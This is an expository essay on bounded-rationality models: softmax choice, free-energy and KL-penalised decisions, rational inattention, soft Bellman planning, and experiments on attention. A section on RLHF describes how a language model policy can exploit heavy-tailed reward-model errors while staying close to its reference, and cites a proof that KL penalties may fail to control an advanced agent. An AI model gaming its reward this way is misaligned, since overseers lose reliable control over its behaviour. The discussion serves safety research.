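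With a target of 3, the commuter always accepts the bridge, but accepts the tunnel 36.8% of the time and the back road 5.0% of the time. The back road comes up on 80% of draws, so the commuter still takes it on 22.6% of mornings. The commuter accepts a given draw with probability 0.177, and so needs 5.66 draws on average.

That is more work than looking at all three routes once. The method saves work when there are very many options. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. With a uniform default and β = 10, their formula gives about 19 draws and an average utility of about 0.89, compared with 0.33 for a policy picked at random. A billion policies with the same spread of utilities would take no more draws than a million. The draws can also run in parallel, because the test for accepting an option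 does not depend on any other option.

However, the agent has to know roughly how good the best option is before it starts. If the commuter sets the target at 4, the choice probabilities stay the same but the average number of draws rises to 15.4. If the target is 2, the average is only 3.2 draws, but the commuter now takes the back road more often than either of the other routes. An agent that doesn't know the highest utility can't tell whether its target is too low.

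### Listing the bridge twice

Under plain softmax, listing the bridge once for each lane raised its total share. A default policy can prevent this. If each lane gets half of the bridge's default probability, each has a weight of 0.05 × 20.1. Their combined share is still 0.566, and the free energy and the number of draws do not change.

Ortega and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the options within a group can have different utilities. Listing the group as a single option gives the same result as listing its members, as long as the group's value is its certainty equivalent and its default probability is the sum of its members' default probabilities.

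The red bus problem now arises in setting the default weights. Suppose the app's list shapes the commuter's habit, so that each bridge lane gets the same default weight as the tunnel. The default is then 1/11 for each lane and for the tunnel, and 8/11 for the back road, and the bridge's total share rises to 0.723. The theory gives the right answer only if the modeller already knows that the commuter's habits treat the two lanes as one road.

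### Does this avoid the regress?

An agent could account for the cost of thinking by subtracting the cost of evaluating each policy from that policy's utility and maximising the difference. Ortega and colleagues object that this replaces one maximisation problem with another that is usually harder. Solving the new problem also has a cost, and subtracting that cost creates a third problem, and so on indefinitely.

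In Ortega and Braun's alternative, the agent tries only to maximise utility, and something interrupts it at a moment it cannot foresee. An outside observer can describe the result as a trade-off between utility and deliberation costs, but the agent never calculates that trade-off. They say the agent must not be able to reason about its constraints at all. It searches at random until its resources run out.

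The rejection sampler supports part of this claim, because a commuter can run it without calculating a KL divergence, a free energy or the cost of another draw. But the sampler needs a value of β. If the commuter sets β by weighing better routes against longer searches, the regress starts again. Evolution, training or a designer could set it instead, but, as with bounded optimality, the theory does not describe how.

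The sampler also doesn't fit the interruption account, because it stops when it accepts an option rather than when time runs out. At β = 1, the commuter is still searching after ten draws on 14% of mornings, and would have no route if the search had to end there.

A search that can stop at any time would keep the best option found so far. Ortega and Braun give the example of someone who draws numbered balls from an urn and remembers the highest number. If the commuter draws eight routes from the default and takes the best, the shares are 0.570, 0.263 and 0.168. These are close to the Gibbs shares, but the rule is different because it depends only on how the routes rank. If the tunnel's value rises from 2 to 2.9, the best-of-eight shares stay the same, whereas under the Gibbs rule the tunnel's share rises from 0.208 to 0.393. Ortega and Braun prove that the two rules converge as β and the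 number of draws grow together. By then, however, both rules almost always pick the best option, so the theorem has little bearing on an agent that stops early.

The free-energy model therefore avoids the regress while the agent is choosing, but the regress returns when we ask where the settings came from. Interruption alone does not produce the KL penalty.

### Rational inattention

So far the commuter has known what each route is worth on average, and the cost has come from acting on that knowledge. In rational inattention, a theory the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, the cost comes from learning about the world. The agent can choose any source of information, however detailed or vague, but more informative sources cost more. Sims measured the cost by mutual information, which is the average KL divergence between the agent's choice probabilities in each state of the world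 and its average choice probabilities across all states. If the commuter takes the same route whether or not the bridge is jammed, the mutual information is zero.

Matejka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved this problem for an agent choosing from a list of options. If information costs λ per nat, the probability of taking action a in state s is

p(a|s) = p̄(a) exp(u(a,s)/λ) / Σ p̄(b) exp(u(b,s)/λ).

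This is the Gibbs rule again, with inverse temperature 1/λ, but the default p̄ is now the agent's own average behavior. The agent chooses p̄ as part of the solution, so the default depends on its prior beliefs. McKay and Matejka (2011), in a conference version of *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, found that the rule is ordinary softmax if the options look equivalent to the agent beforehand.

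Suppose the commuter can pay 1 point per nat to learn about jams. The best default is to take the bridge on 83% of mornings, the tunnel on 17% and the back road never. The commuter then takes the bridge 97% of the time when it is clear and 39% of the time when it is jammed, which averages to 83% because jams occur on a quarter of mornings. This policy uses 0.197 nats and earns 3.262 on average, or 3.065 after the information cost. Always taking the bridge earns 3 and requires no information. Perfect knowledge of jams would earn 3.5 but cost 0.562, leaving 2.938. The commuter therefore does best with a partial check, such as a glance at the traffic from a distance.

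The inattentive commuter's mistakes differ from those of a softmax agent. On a jammed morning, the true payoffs are 0 for the bridge, 2 for the tunnel and 0 for the back road, and ordinary softmax with β = 1 chooses the bridge and the back road 11% of the time each. The inattentive commuter takes the bridge much more often, because it is usually clear, and never takes the back road, which is worse than the tunnel in either state. Every choice is also right given what the commuter has learned. On mornings when the commuter takes the bridge, that information puts the chance of a jam at 12%, so the bridge is worth 3.52. When the commuter takes the tunnel, the chance is 88% and the bridge is worth only 0.48.

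Raising the cost of information does not always make the agent's choices noisier. Once the cost reaches about 1.82 per nat, the commuter's best policy is to learn nothing and take the bridge every day. The commuter then behaves exactly like the benchmark agent. As the cost per nat rose, a free-energy agent with the back-road habit would become more erratic at first and then settle into taking the back road on 80% of mornings.

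Duplicate options cause no difficulty here. The two bridge lanes have the same payoff in every state, so only their combined default probability affects the commuter's payoff and information cost. The commuter chooses that total as before.

### Where does the default come from?

Free-energy models leave the default to the modeller, who might use past behaviour, a uniform distribution or a guess. Rational inattention derives it from the agent's beliefs and payoffs. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) attributes the difference to the number of situations the agent faces. The modeller has to supply the default when the agent faces a single known situation, but when it faces many, the default is its average behaviour across them. Optimising the default for a single situation would be pointless, because a commuter could make "always take the bridge" the default and follow it with no information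 cost.

Gottwald and Braun (2020) point out that an agent needs to know how often each situation arises to optimise its default. This is difficult for an agent with limited computation. Rational inattention explains the default by assuming that the agent has already solved this larger problem, without describing how. The free-energy model does not require the agent to optimise its default, but a modeller who is free to choose the default can fit almost any single set of choice frequencies.

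Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, combines the two defaults. Someone choosing health insurance may not know what each plan covers, and may not know what care they will need. Engh charges separately for learning about the options and learning about the state. The resulting rule is

p(a|s) ∝ φ(a)^η p̄(a)^(1−η) exp(u(a,s)/λ),

where φ is how often the agent comes across each kind of option without looking for it, and η is the cost of learning about options relative to the cost of learning about states. At η = 0 the rule is the one Matejka and McKay found, and at η = 1 it is the free-energy rule with φ as a fixed default. The table applies the rule to the commuter with λ = 1 and with the back-road habit (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) as φ.

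| η | Bridge, when clear | Bridge, when jammed | Back road, all mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 39% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 17% | 3% |
| 1 | 78% | 6% | 21% |

For any η above zero, every option the agent might come across has some chance of being chosen, even one that is worse in every state. Engh attributes this to the agent picking a label, such as the name of a plan, without fully knowing what it refers to. A shopping site could therefore influence choices by changing how often people see each product. Engh shows that the site can help its users, without estimating anyone's utility, by showing a product more if they choose it more often than they come across it.

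The model also gives a way to measure η. Suppose a new product arrives without changing how often people see two existing products relative to each other. If the arrival changes the overall log odds between these two products, it should change the log odds within each state by 1 − η times as much. The same η must fit every state and every pair of products, so data could contradict the model, which is an advantage over a default that the modeller assumes.

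### What sets β?

Ortega and colleagues assume that a single number, β, can summarise every limit on an agent's time, energy and memory. They acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their information cost relates to the time and memory an algorithm uses. The modeller therefore has to estimate β from data or choose its value.

β can represent a price or the effect of a fixed budget. Bhandari shows that these are two versions of the same problem. A commuter who pays 1 point per nat and one who simply cannot use more than 0.849 nats choose the same policy. For the second commuter, 1/β is what a little extra capacity would be worth.

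However, the two commuters respond differently if every payoff doubles. The one with a fixed price for information uses 1.821 nats instead of 0.849 and takes the bridge on 86.6% of mornings instead of 56.6%. The one with a fixed budget is already doing as well as that budget allows and keeps the same policy, which means that β falls to 0.5. An observer therefore needs to see choices at two levels of payoffs to tell a fixed price from a fixed budget.

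### Why the Shannon form?

Both theories use Claude Shannon's measures of information, entropy and mutual information, and the softmax shape of their choice rules depends on them. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, showed that, for a given prior belief, rational inattention with other information costs can reproduce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model. A softmax pattern in the data is therefore evidence for inattention only if there is a separate reason to believe in Shannon's cost. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, add that the costs in this result do not always describe learning, because a more informative source need not cost more.

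Some familiar economic laws also follow from the exponential form alone. When the price of a good rises and the consumer gets enough extra income to offset the loss, standard theory predicts that the consumer will buy less of it. Bhandari derives the same result for the average purchases of a consumer who chooses among affordable bundles by the Gibbs rule. Like Becker's argument, the proof does not require the consumer to be rational.

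Bloedel and colleagues replace Shannon's cost with a much larger family of costs called f-information. Each cost measures how far the agent's information in each state departs from a common reference distribution, and the modeller chooses how to measure that departure. The solution still has two parts, a default and a function that turns payoffs into probabilities, but the function need not be exponential and the default need not equal the agent's average behavior. In one tractable case, Csiszár information, the curvature of the function determines how much more accurate the agent becomes when the reward for a correct answer rises, whereas Shannon's cost allows only one such response.

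Shannon's cost also does not depend on how similar two states are. Suppose the bridge is worth taking if the queue lasts less than 20 minutes and not otherwise, and the payoff is the same for every queue on the same side of that limit. Under Shannon's cost, telling a 19-minute queue from a 21-minute one is no harder than telling a 1-minute queue from an hour-long one. So the commuter's chance of taking the bridge should drop abruptly at 20 minutes, whereas a real commuter would presumably confuse queues near the limit more often than queues far from it.

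To fix this, Bloedel and colleagues propose a cost called nested Shannon entropy. The modeller groups states with similar features, and the agent first learns which group contains the true state and then which state in that group it is. The resulting behavior is closely related to nested logit, but with similar states grouped instead of similar options. As in nested logit, the modeller must choose the groups without guidance from the theory.

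## What changes when the limited agent plans many steps ahead?

So far the commuter has made one choice at a time. In most planning problems, an action now changes the options available later, so an agent also has to predict its own later choices. An agent that will make mistakes later can plan as if it won't, account for the losses those mistakes will cause, or count its own randomness as a benefit. People often call all three kinds of agent "Boltzmann-rational" because each chooses by a softmax rule, but their plans can differ sharply.

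In the daily commute, every route leads back to the same situation, so at β = 1 the commuter takes the bridge on 70.5% of mornings under any of these assumptions. The assumptions lead to different choice probabilities when some actions open up more options than others.

### A perfect plan, carried out noisily

The simplest approach adds noise to the values that a perfect planner would calculate:

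Q\*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) maxᵦ Q\*(s',b).

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and b runs over the actions available in the next state s'. The agent then chooses by softmax over Q\*. Taking the maximum in the formula means valuing every future state as if the agent will act perfectly there, although its choices will be as noisy then as they are now.

Suppose the commuter can take the tunnel for a sure 2 or drive into an interchange with 101 exits. One exit leads to a road worth 3 and the other hundred lead to roads worth 0. The commuter values the interchange at 3, which is what a perfect driver would get from it, and so enters it 73% of the time at β = 1. Once inside, the commuter takes the good exit only 17% of the time, because the small chances of taking each bad exit add up. The interchange is therefore worth 0.50 on average to the commuter, and the average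 payoff across tunnel and interchange trips is 0.90.

A commuter with β = 0, who ignores values, would enter the interchange half the time and earn 1.01 on average. Giving some weight to values therefore makes this agent worse off, because it enters the interchange more often and gets lost there.

### The soft Bellman equation

In the soft Bellman equation, the agent expects its own future noise and values the entropy that comes with it:

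Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s'), where V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s,a)).

V(s), the menu value that Pitis's axioms imply, includes the entropy bonus. The equation applies V(s) at every step, so the bonus accumulates along the agent's path.

As a result, a situation can be attractive just because it offers many actions. At β = 1, a room with 100 worthless actions has a value of ln 100, or 4.6, so an agent offered the room or a sure reward of 3 chooses the room 83% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that when every action has a certain result, the soft Bellman agent takes each complete path with probability proportional to exp(β × its total reward). The room's 100 paths have a weight of 1 each, so together they outweigh the single path to the sure reward, which has a weight of 20.1. This is the red bus problem applied to whole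 plans.

The bonus shrinks as β grows. Above β = 1.54, the sure payoff of 3 has the higher value, and at β = 2 the agent enters the room 20% of the time.

Penalizing KL divergence from a uniform default, instead of rewarding entropy, removes the bonus. This change lowers the value of a situation with n actions by (ln n)/β, so the room's value falls from 4.6 to 0. The table compares the three ways of planning at β = 1, without discounting.

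| How the agent plans | Value of the room | Chance of taking it over a sure 3 | Value of the interchange | Chance of taking it over a sure 2 | Average payoff of the interchange choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect plan, noisy choices | 0 | 5% | 3 | 73% | 0.90 |
| Soft Bellman | 4.61 | 83% | 4.79 | 94% | 0.59 |
| KL charge, uniform default | 0 | 5% | 0.17 | 14% | 1.79 |

The soft Bellman agent foresees that it will get lost in the interchange, but it earns less than the agent that doesn't foresee this, because it adds 4.29 points for entropy to the value of being lost among 101 exits. The KL agent foresees the same behavior and mostly avoids the interchange.

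The KL agent's advantage depends on how the modeller sets the default. In the choice between the room and the sure 3, the default above is uniform at each decision, so the room has a default probability of one half. If the default is instead uniform over the 101 complete paths, the room's default probability is 100/101, and the agent again enters it 83% of the time.

When every situation has the same number of actions and the problem never ends, planning with soft values and planning with a KL penalty lead to the same behavior, because the penalty lowers all values equally. For the daily commute with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the soft value is 33.5 and the value with a KL penalty is 22.5, but the commuter chooses routes the same way in both cases.

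Levine recommends the entropy term to designers partly because it makes a learning system explore. That is a good reason to use the term in training, but not to attribute it to a person, who presumably would not give up 3 points to have a choice among a hundred dead ends.

### How much reward can the noise cost?

An agent that follows the soft Bellman equation, with at most |A| actions available in each situation, loses at most ln|A| / (β(1 − γ)) in reward compared with a perfect agent.

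The soft policy maximises total reward plus 1/β times total entropy, so this sum is at least as high for it as for the perfect policy. Its shortfall in reward therefore cannot exceed 1/β times its total entropy. The entropy at each step is at most ln|A|, and the discounted weights of the steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …, add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the shortfall is at most ln|A|/(β(1 − γ)).

For the commuter with three routes, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the bound is 11.0. A perfect commuter earns 30 in total and the noisy one earns 26.4, so the actual loss is about 3.6. Doubling β halves the bound, while doubling the number of actions adds 6.9 to it. Because the bound is in units of reward, it can exceed the most the agent could earn, and then it guarantees nothing. With 100 actions per step, for example, it rises to 46, which is uninformative if the best possible total is 30. The same bound applies to an agent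 that carries out a perfect plan noisily, since softmax loses at most (ln|A|)/β of value at each step.

Pitis also proves that the soft Bellman agent's actual reward never falls as β rises. The agent with the perfect plan has no such guarantee, as the interchange example showed.

The bound needs a discount factor below 1. Pitis considers an agent with a safe action, which pays 10 and halves the weight of everything later, and a risky action, which costs 25 and doubles that weight. A perfect agent always takes the safe action and gets 20 in total. A softmax agent sometimes takes the risky action, and when β is below about 0.38, no finite value satisfies the soft Bellman equation. Pitis restores a solution by assuming that the distant future stops mattering under every policy, which rules out actions like the risky one.

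### KL control

In the models above, the agent chooses actions and the world determines their results. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006), the agent chooses the probabilities of moving to each next state directly. If it does nothing, the system moves from state x to each next state x' with probability p(x'|x), and these probabilities are called the passive dynamics. The agent can replace them with any probabilities u(x'|x) that rule out the moves that are impossible under p, but it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence of u from p. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that the problem would be trivial without this penalty, because the agent would jump to the most desirable state.

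Let q(x) be the cost of being in state x, and v(x) the lowest expected total cost from x onwards. Then

v(x) = q(x) + min Σ u(x'|x) [ln(u(x'|x)/p(x'|x)) + v(x')],

where the controller minimises over u. Ordinarily this minimum is what makes planning hard, because the planner has to search over actions in every state. The derivation by Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, gets rid of it by defining the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Since v = −ln z, the sum becomes Σ u ln(u/(pz)).

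This would be a KL divergence if the products p(x'|x)z(x') added up to 1. They add up to some other number, G(x) = Σ p(x'|x)z(x'), so Todorov divides by G and corrects for having done so. The sum is then the KL divergence of u from pz/G, minus ln G. Only the divergence depends on u, and it is zero when u = pz/G, which is therefore the best control. What remains is v(x) = q(x) − ln G(x), or equivalently

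z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x').

This equation is linear because each state's desirability is a weighted sum of the others, with weights that the planner knows in advance. The planner can solve it with standard linear algebra and then compute the best control from the solution.

Suppose each ten minutes the commuter dawdles at home costs 1 point, and by habit the commuter leaves at the end of each ten minutes with probability 1/2. Arriving at work ends the problem at no further cost, so z(work) = 1 and z(home) = e⁻¹(½ z(home) + ½). This gives z(home) = 0.225, or a total cost of 1.49. The best control raises the chance of leaving to 0.82. Following the habit would cost 2 on average, and leaving for certain after the first ten minutes would cost 1 + ln 2, or 1.69.

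Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, apply the same idea to whole futures. Under the best control, the probability of each future is proportional to its passive probability times exp(−its total state cost). The lowest achievable cost is minus the logarithm of the average of exp(−total state cost) over passive futures. For the dawdling commuter, that average is Σ (½)ᵏe⁻ᵏ, or 0.225 as before. A planner can therefore estimate the lowest achievable cost by simulating the system without control.

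Some control problems remain hard to solve even when they are restated as problems about probabilities. When Kappen and colleagues tested their approach on stacking blocks, an exact solution for four blocks, six locations and eleven time steps needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a standard approximation, often failed on larger instances, but a slower approximation found a correct plan in every run.

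Todorov's 2006 paper uses linearity to find shortest paths. The passive dynamics are a random walk on a network, and every step before the destination has a high cost. As that cost grows, the KL cost becomes negligible by comparison, and the total cost divided by the cost per step approaches the length of the shortest path. On a small grid with a cost of 50 per step, the rounded results matched the true lengths. The equation stays linear for problems that end at a goal or after a fixed time, and for those that minimise average cost. With a discount factor γ, however, z(x') on the right-hand side is raised to the power γ, so the equation is no longer linear.

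*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* replaces the passive dynamics in Todorov's model with a default policy. This works when each action leads to one known state, because changing the transition probabilities is then the same as changing the policy. The dawdling commuter is an example, because the commuter overrides their own habit. Researchers have since used this version to model how animals and people decide, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023).

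### Optimism about chance

KL control goes wrong when the passive dynamics include events that the agent cannot influence. If the commuter treats the 25% chance of a jam as part of the passive dynamics, the model lets the commuter reduce that chance in exchange for a penalty. With a penalty of 1 point per nat, the best plan lowers the chance of a jam to 0.6%. The bridge then yields 3.98 points on average, minus a penalty of 0.26, so the commuter values it at ln(0.75e⁴ + 0.25), or 3.72. Its true average is 3, because deciding to take the bridge doesn't make a jam less likely.

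Levine arrives at the same formula by treating planning as statistical inference. Each step has an imaginary success marker, which comes up with probability exp(r). (Subtracting a constant from all rewards keeps these probabilities below 1.) The planner assumes that every step succeeded and asks which actions the agent probably took. The trouble is that success is evidence of good luck as well as good choices. The calculation resembles judging the bridge by interviewing only the people who got to work on time. In place of the average value of the next state, it gives

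Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + ln Σ p(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')).

Levine warns that an agent using this rule seeks risk, because one very good outcome can dominate the sum even if the likely outcomes are terrible. If a jam scores −100 instead of 0, the bridge is worth −22 on average, but the formula still gives 3.71. If a jam scores 0 but happens on 80% of mornings, the formula gives the bridge 2.46, so the agent prefers it to the tunnel's sure 2, although the bridge's true average is 0.8.

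Levine corrects this by fixing the transition probabilities at their true values and letting the planner change only the policy. The logarithm then applies to the agent's choices but not to chance, which gives the soft Bellman equation and returns the bridge's value to 3. The correction makes no difference when each action has only one possible result. Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, take a more cautious approach and value each action under the worst transition probabilities in a given set.

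### KL penalties in training language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models, also uses a KL penalty. Developers start with a reference model, π₀, which has learned to predict text. They then train a copy, π, to maximize a reward r, learned from people's judgments, minus a penalty for departing from π₀. The training objective is therefore the free energy with π₀ as the default policy, and the best policy is again the Gibbs rule, proportional to π₀(x) exp(βr(x)) for each response x.

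*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this rule as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior and the reward as evidence. A response is a sequence of short pieces of text, and its KL penalty is the sum of the expected penalties for each piece, so this is a many-step problem with a default policy. When the model is only writing, the next state is the text so far plus the new piece, so the optimism about chance cannot arise. It could arise if the model interacts with a user or a software tool whose replies it does not control.

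The penalty discourages unusual behavior but rules out only what the reference model would never do. Suppose the reference gives a certain kind of response one time in a million, and the reward for it is 10 points higher than for anything else. At β = 1, the best policy gives that response about 2% of the time, roughly 20,000 times as often as the reference does.

Whether this is harmful depends partly on how the errors in the reward are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if huge overestimates are extremely rare (light-tailed errors), loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. If such overestimates are less rare (heavy-tailed errors), some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model.

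A policy can exploit errors in the reward while staying close to the reference policy. Suppose the chance that the reward overestimates a response by more than t points is 1/t². The reference then produces responses overrated by more than a million points with probability 10⁻¹². A policy that produces them one time in a thousand, and otherwise copies the reference, raises its average reward by over 1,000 points, with a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.02 nats. It is hardly more useful, because its responses are nearly always the same as before. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ, equally rare responses would be overrated by only about 28 points, and the same policy would gain about 0.03 points.

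Kwa and colleagues found that errors in the reward models available to them looked light-tailed. They cautioned that later sources of reward might have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in the real world. The result is reassuring about the models they tested, but a developer would have to measure the errors of any new source of reward.

The reference model can also be the weak point. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that a KL penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. The way Bayesian prediction updates suggests why: as a plan unfolds, the predictor assigns higher probability to its remaining steps. If the predictor gives a 1% prior probability to the hypothesis that the trusted person would follow a certain plan, an agent that follows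 the plan incurs a total KL penalty of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the plan lasts. A reward that keeps accumulating will eventually exceed that bound, even if the trusted person would never have followed the plan.

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues judged existing systems too weak to show exactly the failure they had predicted, but their experiment in training a language model suggested that it could matter in practice. They propose replacing the rule in their title, "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The new rule makes the agent more cautious when the predictor is uncertain about what the trusted person would do, whereas under a KL penalty the same uncertainty reduces the penalty for departing from that person's behaviour.

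As Pitis notes, the penalty's coefficient, 1/β, is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, just as β was meaningful only relative to the scale of the commuter's payoffs. If a developer doubles every reward but leaves the coefficient alone, the one-in-a-million response's advantage rises to 20 points, and the best policy produces that response 99.8% of the time instead of 2%.

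## Do information costs measure the effort of thinking?

The KL penalty depends on how far an agent's choices depart from its habits, not on how much work it took to find out what the options were worth. The softmax commuter is given the values 3, 2 and 0. A real commuter would have to estimate them from timetables, traffic reports and guesses about other drivers, and in a hard problem most of the effort goes into estimating the values. An agent that already had them could find the best route by comparing three numbers.

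The amount of information a choice uses also need not reflect how much computation it takes. A typist copying a page of random letters uses 4.7 bits per keystroke, because each letter determines one key out of 26, but hardly has to think. Suppose the city opens either the bridge or the tunnel each morning, equally often, and displays a whole number to show which. The bridge is open if the number has an even number of prime factors. Taking the right route always uses 1 bit, whether the number is 15 or a 600-digit number that no existing computer could factor.

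In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) distinguish the bits needed to encode a policy from the data needed to learn it and the operations needed to run an algorithm. Planning ahead takes more operations than looking up a stored value, but it can produce a policy that takes the same number of bits to encode.

One reply is that agents often find good options by sampling, and the work of sampling does depend on the KL divergence. But the expected number of draws grows exponentially with the divergence. Finding an option takes about a thousand draws at 10 bits and about a million at 20 bits, whereas an information cost proportional to the number of bits only doubles.

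The reply also holds only if the agent has no structure to exploit. Finding a person's number in an alphabetical directory of a million people takes about 20 comparisons, because each one halves the remaining entries, whereas finding the person who has a given number takes about half a million look-ups on average. Yet both searches pick out one entry in a million, which is about 20 bits of information. In both searches, checking an entry takes only a glance. If checking one option took an hour of planning, a count of draws would leave out most of the effort.

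### When one bit is too hard to extract

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proves that the computation an agent needs can be prohibitive even when the amount of information is tiny. The agent has a small, fixed set of states, actions and payoffs, and sees a signal before choosing. It has a full description of the random process that produces signals in each state, but no table of how likely each signal is in each state. Liu counts a decision rule as tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the combined length of the description and the signal.

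Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no tractable rule makes the best choice after every signal unless one action is best in every state. The commuter has no such action, since the bridge is best when it is clear and the tunnel is best when the bridge is jammed. The commuter should switch to the tunnel when the chance of a jam, given the signal, passes 0.5. Liu's method lets us construct a signal after which that chance is 0.4 + 0.2z, where z is the fraction of possible inputs that make a long logical formula true. To choose correctly, the commuter has to know whether more than half of the inputs make the formula true, and nobody knows a fast way to answer that for every formula.

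The proof needs only two possible signals, which can carry at most 1 bit of information about the traffic. Shannon's cost therefore stays small no matter how hard the signal is to interpret.

Settling for an approximately good choice does not help if the guarantee has to hold after every signal. A commuter who always takes the tunnel gets at least half of the best available payoff, whether or not the bridge is jammed, but if P ≠ NP, no tractable deterministic rule can guarantee even 51%. (Liu assumes positive payoffs, so the zeros in the example stand for tiny positive numbers.)

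A guarantee is sometimes easier to achieve if it only has to hold on average. Always taking the bridge earns 3, and even perfect knowledge of jams would earn only 3.5, so ignoring the signal secures at least 86% of the best possible average. Under similar conjectures, no tractable rule guarantees a higher share for every signal process. But if the number of possible signals is limited, the agent can simulate the process many times, count how often each state produces the signal it saw, and act on those counts. With high probability, this brings its average payoff within any chosen positive margin of the best possible.

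These are worst-case results, so they do not show that traffic reports are as hard to interpret as the signals in the proofs. A problem can also be hard because of its options rather than its signals. Liu cites work by Camara (2022) on choices from large menus of products, where choosing well becomes tractable if a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its parts.

### Experiments on attention

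A cost that ignores computation might still predict what people do. Dean and Neligh (2018), in the working-paper version of *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested this with students at two New York universities. Each screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the payoff of each option depended on how many were red. With no time limit, anyone could get every answer right by counting. Most people did not, so their mistakes reflect how much effort they were willing to make.

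In the first experiment, 28 people chose between a sure 50 points and an option that paid 30 or 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 52 or 55 if there were 51. (Each point raised the chance of winning $20.) Telling 49 from 51 was hardly worth the effort, and when there were 51 red balls people took the second option only 28.3% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. Looking carefully was now worth the effort, and people took the second option 55.6% of the time when there were 51 red balls. Softmax cannot produce this increase, because under any random utility model adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Neither can a free-energy rule with a fixed β and fixed default weights. Rational inattention can, because the new option gives people a reason to learn more.

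The second experiment varied the reward for a right answer. The 52 participants got 67% right for 5 points and 75% right for 95 points. A fixed limit on information predicts no improvement, so the data count against it. But a fixed cost per nat predicts far too much improvement. Under Shannon's cost, the log odds of a right answer should rise in proportion to the reward. They were 0.71 at 5 points, so at 95 points they should have been 19 times as high, which means about one mistake in 700,000 answers.

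Averaging over people with different costs could explain part of this gap. However, Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than Shannon's cost predicts in 66 of 221 comparisons, and faster in only 8. The broader theory that people choose attention optimally under *some* cost function did better, with 81% of participants showing no significant departure from it. Dean and Neligh concede that this was an undemanding test. With two options and two states, it requires little more than that accuracy does not fall as the reward rises.

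The third experiment changed the starting odds. Shannon's cost and many others imply that people aim for particular levels of confidence and look at the screen only if the starting odds fall short of them. Someone who ends up 70% sure when the states are equally likely should not look once one state has a 75% chance. Participants who should have stopped looking by this rule were more likely to stop than those who should have kept looking, but most of them still looked. About 30% stopped in each condition, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking.

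The fourth experiment tested the problem with the 19-minute and 21-minute queues. The number of red balls took up to 20 values around 50, and 23 people had to say which side of the threshold it was on, for $10. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50, whereas Shannon's cost predicts equal accuracy for every number.

The published version, Dean and Neligh (2023), reached the same main conclusions. Economists still use Shannon's cost in applied work, partly because it leads to simple formulas. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, applies it to workers choosing short jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Wang estimates that halving the cost of learning about a job would raise the chance that a worker takes it from 2.6% to 8.9%, and would make take-up about three quarters less responsive to wages. If these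 workers respond to incentives as weakly as the students did, such predictions could be quite inaccurate.

### Experiments on habit and time pressure

Lai and Gershman tested a different prediction of information costs, that a limited agent's mistakes should tend to be actions it takes often. Two hundred people online learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures, usually with 2 seconds to respond. In this task, policy complexity is the mutual information between picture and key, the same quantity that determines the information cost in rational inattention.

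In one task, two of the pictures each had two keys that always gave a reward, and one of these keys also gave a reward for the third picture. Plain softmax predicts no preference between two equally good keys, but people preferred the shared one. They also used less complex policies than in a control condition, and earned more reward. In another task, one picture appeared three times as often as the others. When people made mistakes on the other pictures, they were slightly more likely to press the frequent picture's key than another wrong key. Cutting the time limit from 2 seconds to 1 lowered policy complexity and reward, and made people press the most frequent key more often when it was wrong.

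People with more complex policies also took longer, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67 across tasks. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025) connects the framework to the Hick–Hyman law, an older finding that relates response times to the number of available actions. Bits seem to track time in tasks like these. But remembering a key for a picture involves no planning, so the result is weak evidence about problems where most of the time goes into working out values. Most participants also earned less than the maximum reward possible at their policies' complexity, and Lai and Gershman attribute this shortfall to other sources of error.

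*Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (Ortega and Stocker, 2016) used a task that does require computation. Thirty people online solved logic puzzles disguised as patterns of coloured circles. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, one of them correct. Participants had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds and did not know which until just before the end, much like the agent in Ortega and Braun's account, which can be interrupted. With less time, people fell back on the answers they gave most often overall. With these answers as the default, the free-energy rule fitted better than plain softmax, with an average error of 0.035 bits rather than 0.050. The estimated β rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time allowed.

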